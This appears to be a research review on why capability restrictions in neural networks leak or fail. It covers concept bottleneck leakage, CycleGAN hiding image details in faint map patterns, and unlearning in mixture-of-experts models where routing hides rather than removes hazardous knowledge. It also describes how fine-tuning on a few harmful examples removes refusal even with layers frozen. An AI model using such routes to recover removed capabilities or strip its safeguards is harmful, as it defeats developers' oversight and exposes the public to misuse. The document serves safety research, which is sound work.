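If the output is a·x₁ + b·x₂, the average squared error is 1 + a² + b². Training pushes a and b to 0, and the system never learns z, because the network has both parts but nothing that can multiply them. If we add a third component that outputs c·x₁·x₂, the error becomes (1 − c)², training takes c to 1, and the system explains all of the variance. So Spera's rule corresponds to having a component that can combine the parts and an error that trains it to do so.

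The result can also be partial. If A and B each misread their input one time in ten, the best choice of c explains 41% of the variance, whereas Spera's model allows only none or all of it. The theorem's warning about audits still applies to networks, but whether a forbidden capability emerges, and how much of it, depends on details that the model leaves out.

If a developer has the complete list of capabilities and rules, a program can check a combination by calculating its closure in time proportional to the size of the list. Such a list may be feasible for a set of software tools. For a language model, it would have to cover every way the model can combine facts, so the worry of Siddiqui and colleagues that a model could rebuild removed knowledge from harmless pieces still applies. In that case, a developer can test the assembled system as well as its parts.

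### A loss that persists

All of this concerns the system as its developer built it, but other people may later train it further, by accident or because they want the missing capability back. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes a "gold standard" for this situation, under which restoring a capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. The standard is useful because it is possible to meet. Anyone with enough data and computing power can teach a model virology, so no restriction can guarantee that the knowledge will never return, but a restriction can leave an attacker no better off than if they had started with a model that never had that knowledge.

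A network can behave as if it had learned nothing about z and still fall well short of the standard. For example, suppose a network multiplies a reading of z by a weight p and then by a weight q, so the correct value of p·q is 1, and each training step moves each weight by a tenth of its gradient. Starting from p = q = 0.01, training takes 35 steps to bring the product to 0.99. Now suppose the trained network has p = q = 1 and the developer sets q to 0. The output is then 0 for every input. But the gradient on q is proportional to p, which is still 1, so the product is back at 0.99 after 11 steps, about a third as many as training from the start took. Resetting both weights to 0.01 would have met the standard, because relearning would again have taken 35 steps.

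The compensation share doesn't capture this difference, because both versions eventually recover fully. A developer needs both numbers, since the share measures how much is recovered and the standard measures what the recovery takes. The same network also shows why meeting the earlier requirements doesn't guarantee meeting this one. The restriction holds completely until someone unfreezes q, because no error can change q while it is frozen at 0 and no other component reads z.

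The DeepMind researchers don't insist on the full standard. They think raising the cost of restoration is worthwhile, especially for closed models, because outsiders can reach these only through the company's own service and the company can limit how much further training a customer does. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it for as long as they can pay to. Siddiqui and colleagues think controlling the training data is the most robust defence for models with published weights. They cite evidence that unlearning methods can leave traces of what a model has already learned, from which the knowledge re-emerges.

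Before release, a developer can try to restore the capability to estimate how much effort restoration takes, but this gives only an upper limit because an outsider may find an easier method. The effort needed to create the capability is also hard to measure. A proper comparison needs a second model that never learned the capability, which for a large model means pretraining twice. A developer might instead compare a smaller pair of models and hope that the ratio of restoration effort to creation effort carries over. Siddiqui and colleagues regard certifying that a capability is absent, rather than hidden, as an open problem.

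The standard is also a ratio, so it protects little when creation is easy. In the system that reads x₁ and x₂, neither component has learned z before anyone adds the multiplying component. Restoring z takes exactly as much as creating it, which satisfies the standard, but both take only one extra weight and, starting from c = 0 with the same step size, 21 steps of training.

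## Experiments on small systems with jointly trained parts

The systems in the previous sections had a handful of weights, chosen to illustrate the effect. Researchers have also found it in real networks, usually while trying to build something else. Examples include image classifiers that must base their predictions on concepts people understand, networks that translate photographs into maps, and language models from which researchers tried to remove dangerous knowledge.

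### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two steps. The first network estimates the probability that each concept on a human-written list applies to the input. The second network predicts the label from those probabilities alone. For a photograph of an animal, the concepts might include "fur" and "claws", and the label is the species. A person can read the concepts, correct a wrong one and get a revised prediction. The bottleneck restricts the first network, which is supposed to pass on only the listed concepts.

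Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish three ways to train such a model. In independent training, each network learns separately from the correct concepts and labels. In sequential training, the first network learns the concepts, and then the second learns from the first one's outputs. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to maximize

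$$\lambda \log p(c \mid x) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

where x is the input, c the correct concepts, y the correct label, and λ the weight on getting the concepts right.

Their example of leakage is a classifier whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the concepts can't separate them. But the first network can give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for a cat and do the reverse for a dog, and the second network can compare the two numbers. Joint training favours this. Suppose both probabilities start at 0.95 and the first network lowers one of them to 0.94 as a signal. The concept log-likelihood falls by about 0.011, while the label log-likelihood rises by up to 0.69, the difference between a coin flip and certainty. With that maximum gain, the signal improves the training objective unless λ, the weight on the concept term, is above about 65. For a signal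 ten times fainter, λ would have to be above about 650. A larger λ therefore makes the signal fainter, but joint training still favours having one. The first network learns the signal because the label error passes back to it through the second network and the concept probabilities.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) measured how much a jointly trained model can recover this way. They generated data from three independent quantities, each positive half the time, and trained a model to predict whether at least two were positive. The model's bottleneck had only two concepts, the signs of the first two quantities.

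The score was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, counting a tie as half. The two signs determine the label when they agree. When they disagree, which happens in half of all cases, the label depends on the third quantity. A positive and a negative case tie only if both come from this undecided half, which happens a quarter of the time, so the best possible AUC from the signs alone is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875. A network trained on the true signs scored 0.875, and the jointly trained model scored 0.999. With 1 as the unrestricted score, the compensation share is 0.99.

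The two concept outputs were supposed to carry something else, but they also carried information about the missing third sign. Each output alone predicted that sign with an AUC of about 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabelled output to hold the missing information, but it did not reliably pick up the third sign, and the labelled outputs still carried information about it.

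Leakage can occur without joint training, so cutting the feedback path does not fully prevent it. In another of their experiments, the first network learned to recognize handwritten fours and fives, and the second then learned to say whether a digit was odd or even. The data for the second task contained no fours or fives, so the correct concepts were useless and a classifier built on them should have scored 50%. It scored 69%, although the label error never reached the first network. The first network's probability that a digit is a four depends on how far the image lies from its boundary between fours and everything else, and that distance carries information about which other digit it is. If the unrestricted accuracy is taken as 100%, the classifier achieved a 0.38 share of the possible gain over chance. The two tasks are too different for the gap between 0.99 with joint training and 0.38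 without it to measure what joint training adds.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested a method that makes the concept representations uncorrelated. Information still leaked, because uncorrelated quantities can depend on each other in other ways.

#### What stopping the leak costs

The most direct remedy is to round each concept to yes or no and train the two networks independently. Havasi and colleagues call these hard concepts and treat them as resistant to leakage. This removes the feedback path and most of the substitute information. It also removes the accuracy that came from leakage, and accuracy falls further when the list of concepts is less complete. Havasi and colleagues propose a completeness score, which is the information the concepts give about the label divided by the information the concepts and the input give about it together. In the three-quantity task, the two listed signs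 determine the label half the time, so the score is 0.5 if the input determines the label.

They recover the accuracy by adding a side channel, a few extra yes-or-no variables that the model learns from the label error. They report that this improves accuracy without harming the concept predictions, and that a user can switch the channel off when every prediction has to rest on the listed concepts. A side channel suits a developer who wants the concepts to match their names. It would be a bad choice for someone who wanted to keep the third quantity out of the second network, because the channel is meant to pass that quantity through.

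Hard concepts can leak information too. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random cuts through the input space, contained more information about the data than they expected. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues proposed keeping soft probabilities but obtaining them by Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random units disabled. They say the resulting probabilities contain no leaked information.

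More recent work has concentrated on measurement. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts. That is the numerator of the compensation share with the floor set at the true concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a finer measure, the concept-task leakage of each concept:

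$$\text{CTL} = \max\left(0, \frac{I(\hat c; y) - I(c; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here ĉ is the predicted concept, c is the true one, I is the information one quantity gives about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label. In the three-quantity task, one true sign gives 0.19 bits of information about the label, which has 1 bit of uncertainty, so a predicted sign that fully revealed the label would have a CTL of 0.81.

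*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the measure for four designs. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052. Two richer designs, which replace the single probability with a vector or a probability distribution, scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Ranking the designs by this score would therefore favor the one with no bottleneck. Each score comes from a single training run. The measure also considers each concept separately, so it can understate a signal like the one in the cat and dog example, where the difference between two probabilities reveals the label. A companion measure of how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other may catch some of these cases.

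### Hidden signals in translated images

CycleGAN is a system that learns to turn images of one kind into another without matched pairs to copy from. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on roughly 1,000 aerial photographs and maps. One network, F, turns a photograph into a map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. Two further networks learn to distinguish generated images from real ones, and training pushes F and G to produce images that pass as real. A second part of the objective penalizes failure to get back to the starting image:

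$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|$$

This reconstruction term was meant to make the map correspond to the photograph, with roads in the same places. Requiring maps to look real restricts F, since a real map leaves out most of what a photograph contains.

The reconstructions were more accurate than the generated maps seemed to allow. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain gray, yet G reconstructed the dots exactly. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the map's apparently blank regions, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern that real maps lacked.

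The objective rewards this because many photographs share one correct map. Suppose two equally common photographs differ only in whether a roof is black (0) or white (1). If F draws the same gray block for both, G must draw the same roof for both, and the average error on each roof pixel is 0.5 whatever shade it uses. If F makes one block very slightly lighter than the other, G can learn to use the difference, and the error falls to 0. Such a small change barely affects how realistic the map looks. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, so shifting each by either nothing or one brightness level out of 256 could store about 24 kilobytes of such signals.

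Feedback from the reconstruction error therefore passes through G, then through the pixels of the map, and into F, and both networks adapted. Chu and colleagues showed that adding a faint pattern to almost any map could make G output almost any chosen photograph. The pattern needed for this got weaker as training went on, which means G was becoming more sensitive to the kind of signal that F was producing.

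Noise with an amplitude of about three brightness levels was enough to disrupt the reconstruction almost as much as any noise could, and saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied slowly across the image had little effect, so most of the information was in differences between neighbouring pixels. Adding noise or compressing the map after training therefore breaks the channel, but it also ruins the reconstruction. This result is less useful to a developer than it seems, because a system trained with compression would still be trained to reduce the reconstruction error, which would favour whatever signals survive compression.

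Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth, hidden channel to the map for the extra information, but left this for future work. Like the side channel in a concept bottleneck model, it would protect the visible map by giving the information a permitted route. Others have since used the defect deliberately. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey of techniques for hiding data in pictures, describes one such scheme, which uses CycleGAN's reversibility.

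### Unlearning in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts language model splits many of its layers into small networks called experts. In each such layer, a router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process it. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for instance, uses six of 64.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge. It makes the model worse on a "forget set" of unwanted text while a second term in the objective protects its performance on a "retain set" of other text. In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied four standard methods to two mixture-of-experts models and two ordinary ones. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to increase its error on the forget set. On a Qwen model, it cut accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge from 42% to 30%, where guessing gives 25%. But it also cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad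 test of general knowledge, from 60% to 34%.

General ability collapsed because the router changed which experts handled the forget set. On a narrow topic, six to nine experts in each layer handled most of the tokens. As unlearning went on, the router sent the forget set to fewer of these experts and to more that had nothing to do with the topic. The error on the forget set rose as intended, but the experts that held the knowledge kept it, and unlearning damaged the unrelated experts instead.

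A model with one expert shows why unlearning can change the router more than the expert. Let the output be p·k, where k is what the expert knows, p is how much of the query reaches it, and both start at 1. Unlearning pushes (p·k)² towards 0 and stops when p·k reaches 0.1. If p and k change at the same rate, both end at 0.32. If p changes four times as fast, it ends at 0.12 and k at 0.87, so anyone who sets p back to 1 gets 87% of the knowledge. In the earlier examples, a second component relearned what the first had lost, but here changes in the router satisfy the training objective before the expert loses much. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gradients on the routers than on the experts, which fits the unequal case.

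Zhuang and colleagues froze the routers and trained only the experts, but the Qwen model's general accuracy still fell to 32%. A router's choice depends on its input as well as its weights, and that input comes from earlier layers whose experts were still changing, so training could still alter the routing.

The paper's own fix, SEUF, identifies the single expert most active on the forget set, trains only that expert and its router, and adds a penalty whenever the router stops choosing that expert. Combined with RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget text, SEUF kept the Qwen model's general accuracy at 54% instead of 36%, with hazardous-knowledge accuracy at 25%. SEUF changed only 0.06% of the weights. Choosing the expert at random left hazardous-knowledge accuracy at 35%.

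#### Disagreement over one expert

Zhuang and colleagues found that unlearning more experts lowered general accuracy. At the same level of forgetting, DeepSeek's general accuracy was 51% when one expert was unlearned, 47% with six from one layer, and 29% with three from different layers.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, dispute the conclusion and attribute the damage to unequal protection. An expert's weights change only when the router sends it tokens, so the protective training reaches an expert in proportion to how often the retain set uses it. If the objective weights forgetting and preservation equally, an expert that handles 40% of the forget tokens and 5% of the retain tokens is trained with eight times as much weight on forgetting as on preservation. Increasing the protective term everywhere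 would mostly strengthen it for experts that already have enough protection. Their method, TRACE, selects every expert with unusually high activity on the forget set and gives more weight to retain tokens that pass through those experts.

This kept general accuracy on the Qwen model at 58%, against 49% for SEUF and 60% before unlearning, with hazardous-knowledge accuracy within about a point of SEUF's. On DeepSeek, general accuracy was 55%, against 46% for SEUF and 57% before unlearning. In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, the reweighting added about 5% to training time.

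An accuracy near 25% is still ambiguous, because a model that has lost the knowledge and a model that routes around it can both score that low. To tell them apart, Zhu and colleagues overrode the router after unlearning and forced each question through the experts that the original model would have used. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 26% to 37% with no protection for routing and from 25% to 33% with SEUF, so the penalty on the router reduced the problem but did not remove it.

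Zhu and colleagues report these gains as recovery rates of 11% and 8%, which match the differences in percentage points. The rates would be higher if calculated as fractions of what unlearning removed. For example, if the unprotected model had started at 42%, as the Qwen model of Zhuang and colleagues did, 11 points would be more than two thirds of the loss.

GRIP blocks the router's shortcut more strictly. At each training step it removes any part of a router update that would change which experts process the retain set, but lets the experts change freely. A version that needs less compute lets unlearning run normally and corrects the routers once at the end. The comparison below uses RMU. Routing stability is the overlap between the experts chosen for the retain set before and after unlearning, where 1 means no change.

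| Treatment of the router | Accuracy on hazardous questions | Accuracy on retained knowledge | Routing stability | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 26% | 35% | 0.43 | 1.0× |
| Frozen weights | 26% | 32% | 0.57 | 1.0× |
| GRIP, every step | 24% | 65% | 0.96 | 1.71× |
| GRIP, one correction at the end | 28% | 66% | 0.99 | 1.21× |

Under forced routing, the step-by-step version's accuracy rose only from 24% to 27%. It also did better against an attacker without access to the weights, who put five worked examples in the prompt. This raised accuracy to 38% for the unprotected model, 33% for SEUF and 28% for GRIP. Zhuang and colleagues had found SEUF robust to optimized attack prompts, but they used a different benchmark and a different attack, so the results don't directly contradict each other. A stricter constraint, which kept every routing score for the retain set unchanged,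 left accuracy on hazardous questions at 38%, so the model had unlearned almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that routing stays fixed, and they assume that the unwanted data had little influence on the original router.

### From small systems to large ones

Small systems are good for establishing a cause. In the three-quantity task, the experimenters knew the best score possible without leakage, so extra information must have passed through the concepts to produce a score of 0.999. Chu and colleagues could add noise to a map and see the reconstruction fail. Experimenters rarely know the limit without leakage this exactly for a large language model.

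The size of the effect doesn't transfer in the same way. Mahinpei and colleagues report that leakage varies with the network's architecture and training settings and grows with the number of concepts. Their share of 0.99 also depends on their task, in which the permitted concepts leave half of the cases undecided. If those concepts had settled the label in 99% of cases, a leak could have added little.

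The mixture-of-experts experiments use much larger systems. The two models that Zhu and colleagues used have about 14 billion and 30 billion weights. GRIP's retained accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher than SEUF's on the smaller model and 7 or 8 points higher on the larger. This is some evidence that the router problem isn't limited to one model, but two sizes are too few to show a trend. Zhuang and colleagues left out bigger models such as DeepSeek-R1 because they lacked the computing power.

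## Experiments that freeze or remove parts of trained language models

An ordinary language model has no bottleneck with labelled concepts and no router, so researchers don't know in advance which part does what. To restrict a function, they first have to find the weights that perform it, often by removing a candidate part and checking what the model can no longer do. The rest of the model may then make up for the removed part, either at once or after more training.

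### Repair within a single calculation

McGrath and colleagues measured in two ways how much an attention layer matters. They tested a model with 32 layers and about 7 billion weights on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". Each layer in such a model adds its output to a running total, from which the model calculates a score for each possible next word. They first measured how much a layer adds directly to the score of a word such as "baseball". For the second measurement, they replaced the layer's output with what it produced on other prompts, let the later layers run, and recorded how far the score fell.

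Removing a layer should lower the leading word's score by at least the layer's direct contribution, because later layers may also depend on the missing one. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less, because other layers made up for some of the loss. For example, when the experimenters replaced attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. The MLP layers near the end of the network, which process each word separately, tend to lower the leading word's score, and they lowered it less when an earlier layer stopped promoting that word. This change in the MLP layers accounted for more of the compensation when the removed layer was deeper, and for almost all of it when layer 23 was removed.

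McGrath and colleagues then summed the changes in all the later layers and compared the total with the removed layer's contribution. The later layers restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest. On average, the repair was incomplete for every layer past the 13th. They also report a figure of 92% for layer 23, but this measures how closely the repair followed the size of the loss, not how much of the loss it restored.

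*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* removed single attention heads and found some self-repair even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later component could compensate.

The explanation is that the model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size before it calculates the scores. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it, the score changes by

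$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\cdot \text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\cdot \text{change in the head's contribution}$$

Suppose the score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the divisor so that S/S′ is 1.02. The score becomes (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The smaller divisor has made up the other 0.19, although no other component has taken over the head's work. The researchers estimate that this effect could account for about 30% of self-repair.

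When a single head was removed, the amount of repair varied greatly from one word to the next, and it sometimes overshot, so that the model did better without the head. The neurons responsible also differed between prompts. It is unclear why models repair themselves, since nobody removes their layers in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks a layer by accident and so favours networks that still work when this happens.

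Self-repair is capability that deleting a component never removed, so a developer would see it in a test run before anything else trains.

### Relearning after pruning

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to pick out the names of people, places and organizations in text. They then ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and resumed training on the same task.

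Pruning reduced DistilBERT's score on the task from 0.937 to 0.034, where 1 is perfect. The score recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight. If we take the score just after pruning as the floor, the compensation share was 0.98 after two passes and 0.99 after eight.

The evidence from DistilGPT2 is much weaker. Pruning lowered its score only from 0.434 to 0.385, and retraining raised it to 0.507. The extra training evidently improved the model beyond repairing the damage, so recovery and ordinary improvement are hard to tell apart. Pruning the same number of neurons at random lowered the score much more, from 0.443 to 0.219, which is odd if the ranking had found the neurons the task relied on most. Lo and colleagues note that recovery was slower after random pruning and treat fast recovery as specific to pruned concepts, but greater damage might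 take longer to repair.

Lo and colleagues also looked for where the concept had gone. In DistilBERT, 22% of the neurons in the last layer had responded strongly to place names. After pruning and retraining, 9% of the layer's remaining neurons did, while the share two layers earlier rose from 14% to 20%. Some of this shift comes from the measure, which ranks neurons against each other. Pruning removes the top-ranked neurons, so the layers that had the most of them lose the most and would show a lower share even if the concept had not moved. In DistilGPT2, the direction of the shift is uncertain because they give two inconsistent figures for the last layer of the unpruned model, 26% and 7%. In the larger GPT-2, the concept ended up spread fairly evenly across its layers.

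The neurons that picked up place names tended to be ones that had already responded to something similar. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two further passes it responded to "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight it responded to a mixture of old and new words. The pattern was loose, and Lo and colleagues warn against inferring a definite link from it. But it fits the noisy-copy system, where B could replace A only because B already carried a reading of the same quantity.

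The retraining data in this experiment contained place names with their correct labels, so the surviving neurons could learn directly from each name the model missed. Recovery after unlearning needs to be tested separately, because a developer who removes a capability for safety would normally not go on to train the model on it, although someone else might.

### Freezing the parts that carry refusal

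Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken this behaviour. One defence is to find the weights responsible for refusing and freeze them while a customer trains the rest. The unwanted behaviour here is compliance with harmful requests, so the compensation share is the rise in compliance when those weights are frozen divided by the rise when they are not.

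In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a set of about 3% of the weights in Llama-2-7B-chat whose removal raised the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse from 0 to over 90%, while most of its general ability survived. This gave them reason to hope that freezing such weights would preserve safety during fine-tuning. But when they froze the weights that mattered most for safety and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary instructions, the protection was weak. After fine-tuning on 10 examples, the unrefused share was 53% with nothing frozen and 23% with 67% of the weights frozen, the largest portion they tested. With 50 examples, the shares were 91% and 85%, and with 100 they were 94% and 89%. Dividing the share with freezing by the share without it gives compensation shares of 0.43, 0.93 and 0.95.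 Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, froze whole layers instead. In each of four chat models, they identified a band of five to nine adjacent layers near the middle where the model's internal states for harmful and harmless questions begin to differ. Fine-tuning on thousands of harmless examples raised the share of harmful questions the models answered by an average of 25.5 percentage points with nothing frozen, but by only 3.5 points with the band frozen, a compensation share of 0.14. The models with the band frozen did about as well on the new task as those with nothing frozen.

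Li and colleagues also froze the scattered weights picked out by the method of Wei and colleagues, in the same proportion as their band. This gave no protection. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 44% of harmful questions with or without that freeze, and 10% with the band frozen. Li and colleagues suggest that the scattered weights may have more to do with understanding language than with safety. It may also matter that freezing scattered weights leaves others free to change in every layer, whereas freezing a band leaves none free within it.

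#### The damage moves

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six models on 100 harmful examples each, which nearly eliminated refusal. To locate the damage, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same request and copied the original's full internal state into the fine-tuned one at a single layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying at an early layer changed nothing, but copying at about layer 15 or later restored refusal.

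Lee and colleagues then froze everything up to that depth, which was 18 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, and repeated the fine-tuning. Refusal was 0.92 to 0.96 in the original model and 0.00 to 0.01 after fine-tuning, the same as with nothing frozen. In the other five models they froze between half and five sixths of the layers, and refusal ended at 0.03 or less.

When Lee and colleagues searched for the damage again in the frozen Llama model, it had moved to later layers. Copying the original state at layers 18, 21 or 24 no longer helped, and refusal came back only from layer 27 or 28. The later layers had been free to change in both runs, but their changes were enough to stop the model refusing, even with a clean state from below, only in the second run, when the lower layers were fixed. This looks like the noisy-copy system, where B had no error to reduce until A was restricted. Lee and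 colleagues caution that the changes in the later layers may still have contributed in the first run by interacting with the damage below.

Freezing only the first 6 layers did not move the damage from layer 15. Freezing more of the model roughly halved the total change in the weights, but each set of weights that could still change did so by about 50% more.

Compensation also depends on the model. When Lee and colleagues left only one layer free, Llama-3.1-8B and three of the other models still ended with refusal at 0.11 or less. The two OLMo-2 models kept much higher refusal, at 0.66 to 0.73 for the smaller one with 31 of its 32 layers frozen and 0.90 to 0.96 for the larger one with 39 of 40 frozen.

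#### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Wei and colleagues counted a request as refused if the response contained certain phrases. Li and colleagues counted the questions a model was willing to answer and had GPT-4 rate how harmful the answers were. Lee and colleagues looked for refusal phrases, checked that the text was coherent, and separately used the Llama-Guard classifier to judge whether each response was safe.

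The two measures can give very different results. After the freeze, the larger OLMo-2 model almost never refused explicitly, which gives a compensation share of about 1. But Llama-Guard rated 23% to 63% of its responses unsafe, compared with 89% to 95% without the freeze. Using the midpoints of these ranges, the share is 0.47. Across the six models, the proportion of responses that were not refusals but still counted as safe rose from 7% to 30%. Many of these included a warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, one model replied that creating it "is highly illegal and unethical". Freezing therefore preserved some safe behavior that a search for refusal phrases misses. It preserved little on Llama-3.1-8B, where Llama-Guard still rated about 90% of the responses unsafe.

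Lee and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on Li's four models with Li's bands of layers frozen, and refusal ended between 0.00 and 0.19. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere did about as well. Most of the protection was gone whether it was measured by refusal phrases or by Llama-Guard, so the choice of measure doesn't explain why Li and colleagues found so much protection.

Knowing about the freeze makes little difference to the attacker in these experiments, who only trains whatever weights remain free. Gradient updates change those weights without anyone having to know where they are. Lee and colleagues tested the freeze against an attacker who knew about it, and they present the lack of such a test as the main weakness of the earlier work, but Wei and Li also trained the unfrozen weights. Such knowledge can matter a great deal for other defences.

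The two studies differed most in their data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on mixtures that contained harmful examples, and protection weakened as the harmful portion grew. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, and they incorrectly write that Li's evaluation used only ordinary or backdoor data (data meant to make the model comply when a trigger appears). The table compares the two tests. Where the source gives a range over several runs, the compensation share uses the midpoint.

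| Harmful part of the data | Model | Layers frozen | Not refused, nothing frozen | Not refused, layers frozen | Compensation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Llama-2-7B-chat | 9 of 32 | 26% | 8% | 0.27 |
| 5% | Phi-3-mini | 5 of 32 | 59% | 8% | 0.13 |
| 5% | Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 90–100% | 8–26% | 0.12 |
| 9% | Llama-2-7B-chat | 9 of 32 | 54% | 26% | 0.46 |
| 9% | Phi-3-mini | 5 of 32 | 91% | 23% | 0.25 |
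| 15% | Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 98–100% | 86–92% | 0.89 |
| 17% | Llama-2-7B-chat | 9 of 32 | 94% | 68% | 0.73 |
| 17% | Phi-3-mini | 5 of 32 | 99% | 79% | 0.80 |
| 35% | Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 98–100% | 96–100% | 0.99 |

The Llama-3.1-8B rows come from Lee and colleagues and the others from Li and colleagues. The pattern is similar although the models, bands and measures differ. Freezing prevents most of the damage when about one example in twenty is harmful, but little of it when one in six is. Lee and colleagues used only harmful data in their main experiment, while Li and colleagues mostly used data with no harmful examples.

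How well freezing protects refusal depends on the amount of harmful data as well as its proportion. Fine-tuning on 5 harmful examples alone removed refusal from Llama-3.1-8B when nothing was frozen, but the freeze kept the refusal rate at 0.91 to 0.96. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network kept it at only 0.16 to 0.24, so the position of the frozen layers mattered. The protection held at 10 examples but had collapsed by 25. The smaller OLMo-2 model stayed near its original refusal rate at 25 examples, and two other models kept part of theirs. Results were unclear for the remaining two models, because the small amounts tested did not remove refusal from one even with nothing frozen, and freezing the wrong layers protected the other almost as well.

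This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which weak feedback took thousands of steps to have its full effect. A small amount of harmful data gives the unfrozen layers little error to learn from and few updates. Lee and colleagues conclude that the freeze helps a company that sells fine-tuning when a customer's data accidentally contains a few harmful examples. It doesn't protect against someone who can choose how many to include.

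Wei's result fits this account less well, because freezing failed with 50 examples even though the fine-tuning data was harmless. But harmless data weakened the unfrozen model's refusals far more in Wei's test than in Li's. The same Llama-2 model failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests after 100 examples in Wei's test, but was willing to answer only 11% after thousands in Li's. Some of that gap may come from the different ways of counting, and the data differed as well. Nobody has run both freezes under identical conditions with both measures.

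### What these models had already learned

The unfrozen layers in these experiments had little to learn, because refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. To make the model comply with a request about fraud, they only had to stop the refusal and didn't need to learn anything about fraud.

Lee and colleagues found evidence that models can still recognize harmful requests after fine-tuning. They trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the original model's internal states, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned model. It still ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one between 75% and 99.5% of the time. Classifiers trained on three base models, which had no safety training, did so 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 95% to 98% for classifiers trained on the safety-trained versions. Most of the ability to tell the prompts apart therefore seems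 to come from pretraining.

Li and colleagues had concluded that base models lack this ability, because the average angle between internal states was no larger for a harmful and a harmless question than for two harmless ones. An average over all directions can miss a difference that lies in only a few of them, but a trained classifier can detect it. The band they froze may therefore contain the step from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it, and a later layer can undo that step while the band stays unchanged.

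A missing skill is different because the unfrozen layers would have to learn it. If a model had never learned virology, fine-tuning on 100 examples would presumably teach those layers few of the facts. The freezing results provide little evidence about how readily that kind of compensation occurs. The pruning results are slightly more relevant, but Lo and colleagues used small models and studied place names, a concept the surviving neurons had probably been exposed to in many forms during pretraining.

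In all of these studies, the experimenters also had to find the relevant part after training, because nobody had trained the models to keep refusal, or place names, in one place. Even when removing or restoring a part changes the behaviour, other parts may be able to do the same job. Llama-3.1-8B had such parts in its upper layers, and they showed no sign of doing the job on their own until the lower layers were frozen.

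## Experiments that assign data to separate modules during pretraining

A developer can choose part of a model before training, steer a skill into it, and delete that part afterwards, instead of searching the finished model for the part that holds the skill. Gradient routing steers the skill by controlling which weights each piece of training data can change. The experiments below apply it during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text and picks up most of its knowledge.

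### How gradient routing works

In ordinary training, the program works backwards from the error L. For each value v inside the network, it finds every later value u that depends directly on v and adds up their contributions to the gradient. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply each contribution by a number α that depends on the training example i:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^{i}_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L_i}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

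The tilde marks the altered gradient, which the program uses to update the weights as usual. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 on a connection, the weights behind it learn nothing from example i through that connection. A negative α reverses the gradient, so training makes those weights worse at the example. The value of α does not change the network's output for the example.

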